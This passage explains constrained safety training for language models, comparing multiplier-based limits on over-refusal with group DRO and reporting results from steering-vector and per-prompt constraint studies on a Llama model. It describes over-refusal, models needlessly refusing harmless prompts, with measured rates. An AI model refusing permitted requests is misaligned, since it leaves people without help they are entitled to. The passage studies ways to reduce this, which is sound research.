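A developer can instead limit over-refusal, for example by requiring the model to refuse at most 5% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Training then minimizes the loss on harmful prompts plus a multiplier times the amount by which over-refusal exceeds the limit. The multiplier acts like a group weight, but it grows only while the model is over the limit and shrinks when the model is under it. Group DRO, by contrast, keeps reducing the higher of the two groups' losses, even if the other rises, until the losses are equal or the higher one stops falling. A constraint therefore suits developers who consider harmful answers worse than needless refusals and can say how many needless refusals they will accept.

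*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) shows this in the training of steering vectors, which change a model's behavior by altering its internal activations. As the model refused harmful prompts more strongly, its refusals of harmless ones initially exceeded their limit. The multiplier rose and brought them back within the limit over the first 150 steps.

A model can meet a limit on the average and still handle some prompts badly. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) therefore gives each prompt its own constraint and multiplier. The probability of refusal must be above a floor on each unsafe prompt and below a ceiling on each safe one. Within these limits, the model stays as close as possible to a helpful reference model. A relaxed version lets the model miss the limits on individual prompts, with a penalty, so that one prompt that is mislabeled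 or whose limit can't be met does not dominate training.

Training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with individual constraints made it refuse all unsafe test prompts and lowered its win rate on ordinary instructions by 5%. Average constraints and the other baselines lowered the win rate by 9% at the same refusal rate. Among the 5% of test prompts with the largest violations, the average violation was 0.09 with individual constraints and 0.31 with average constraints.

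These figures support worst-case safety training that includes harmless prompts, but Hounie and colleagues used general instructions both as safe training prompts and to measure helpfulness. Repeating the experiment with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, in both training and testing, would show whether individual constraints prevent over-refusal where it is most common.
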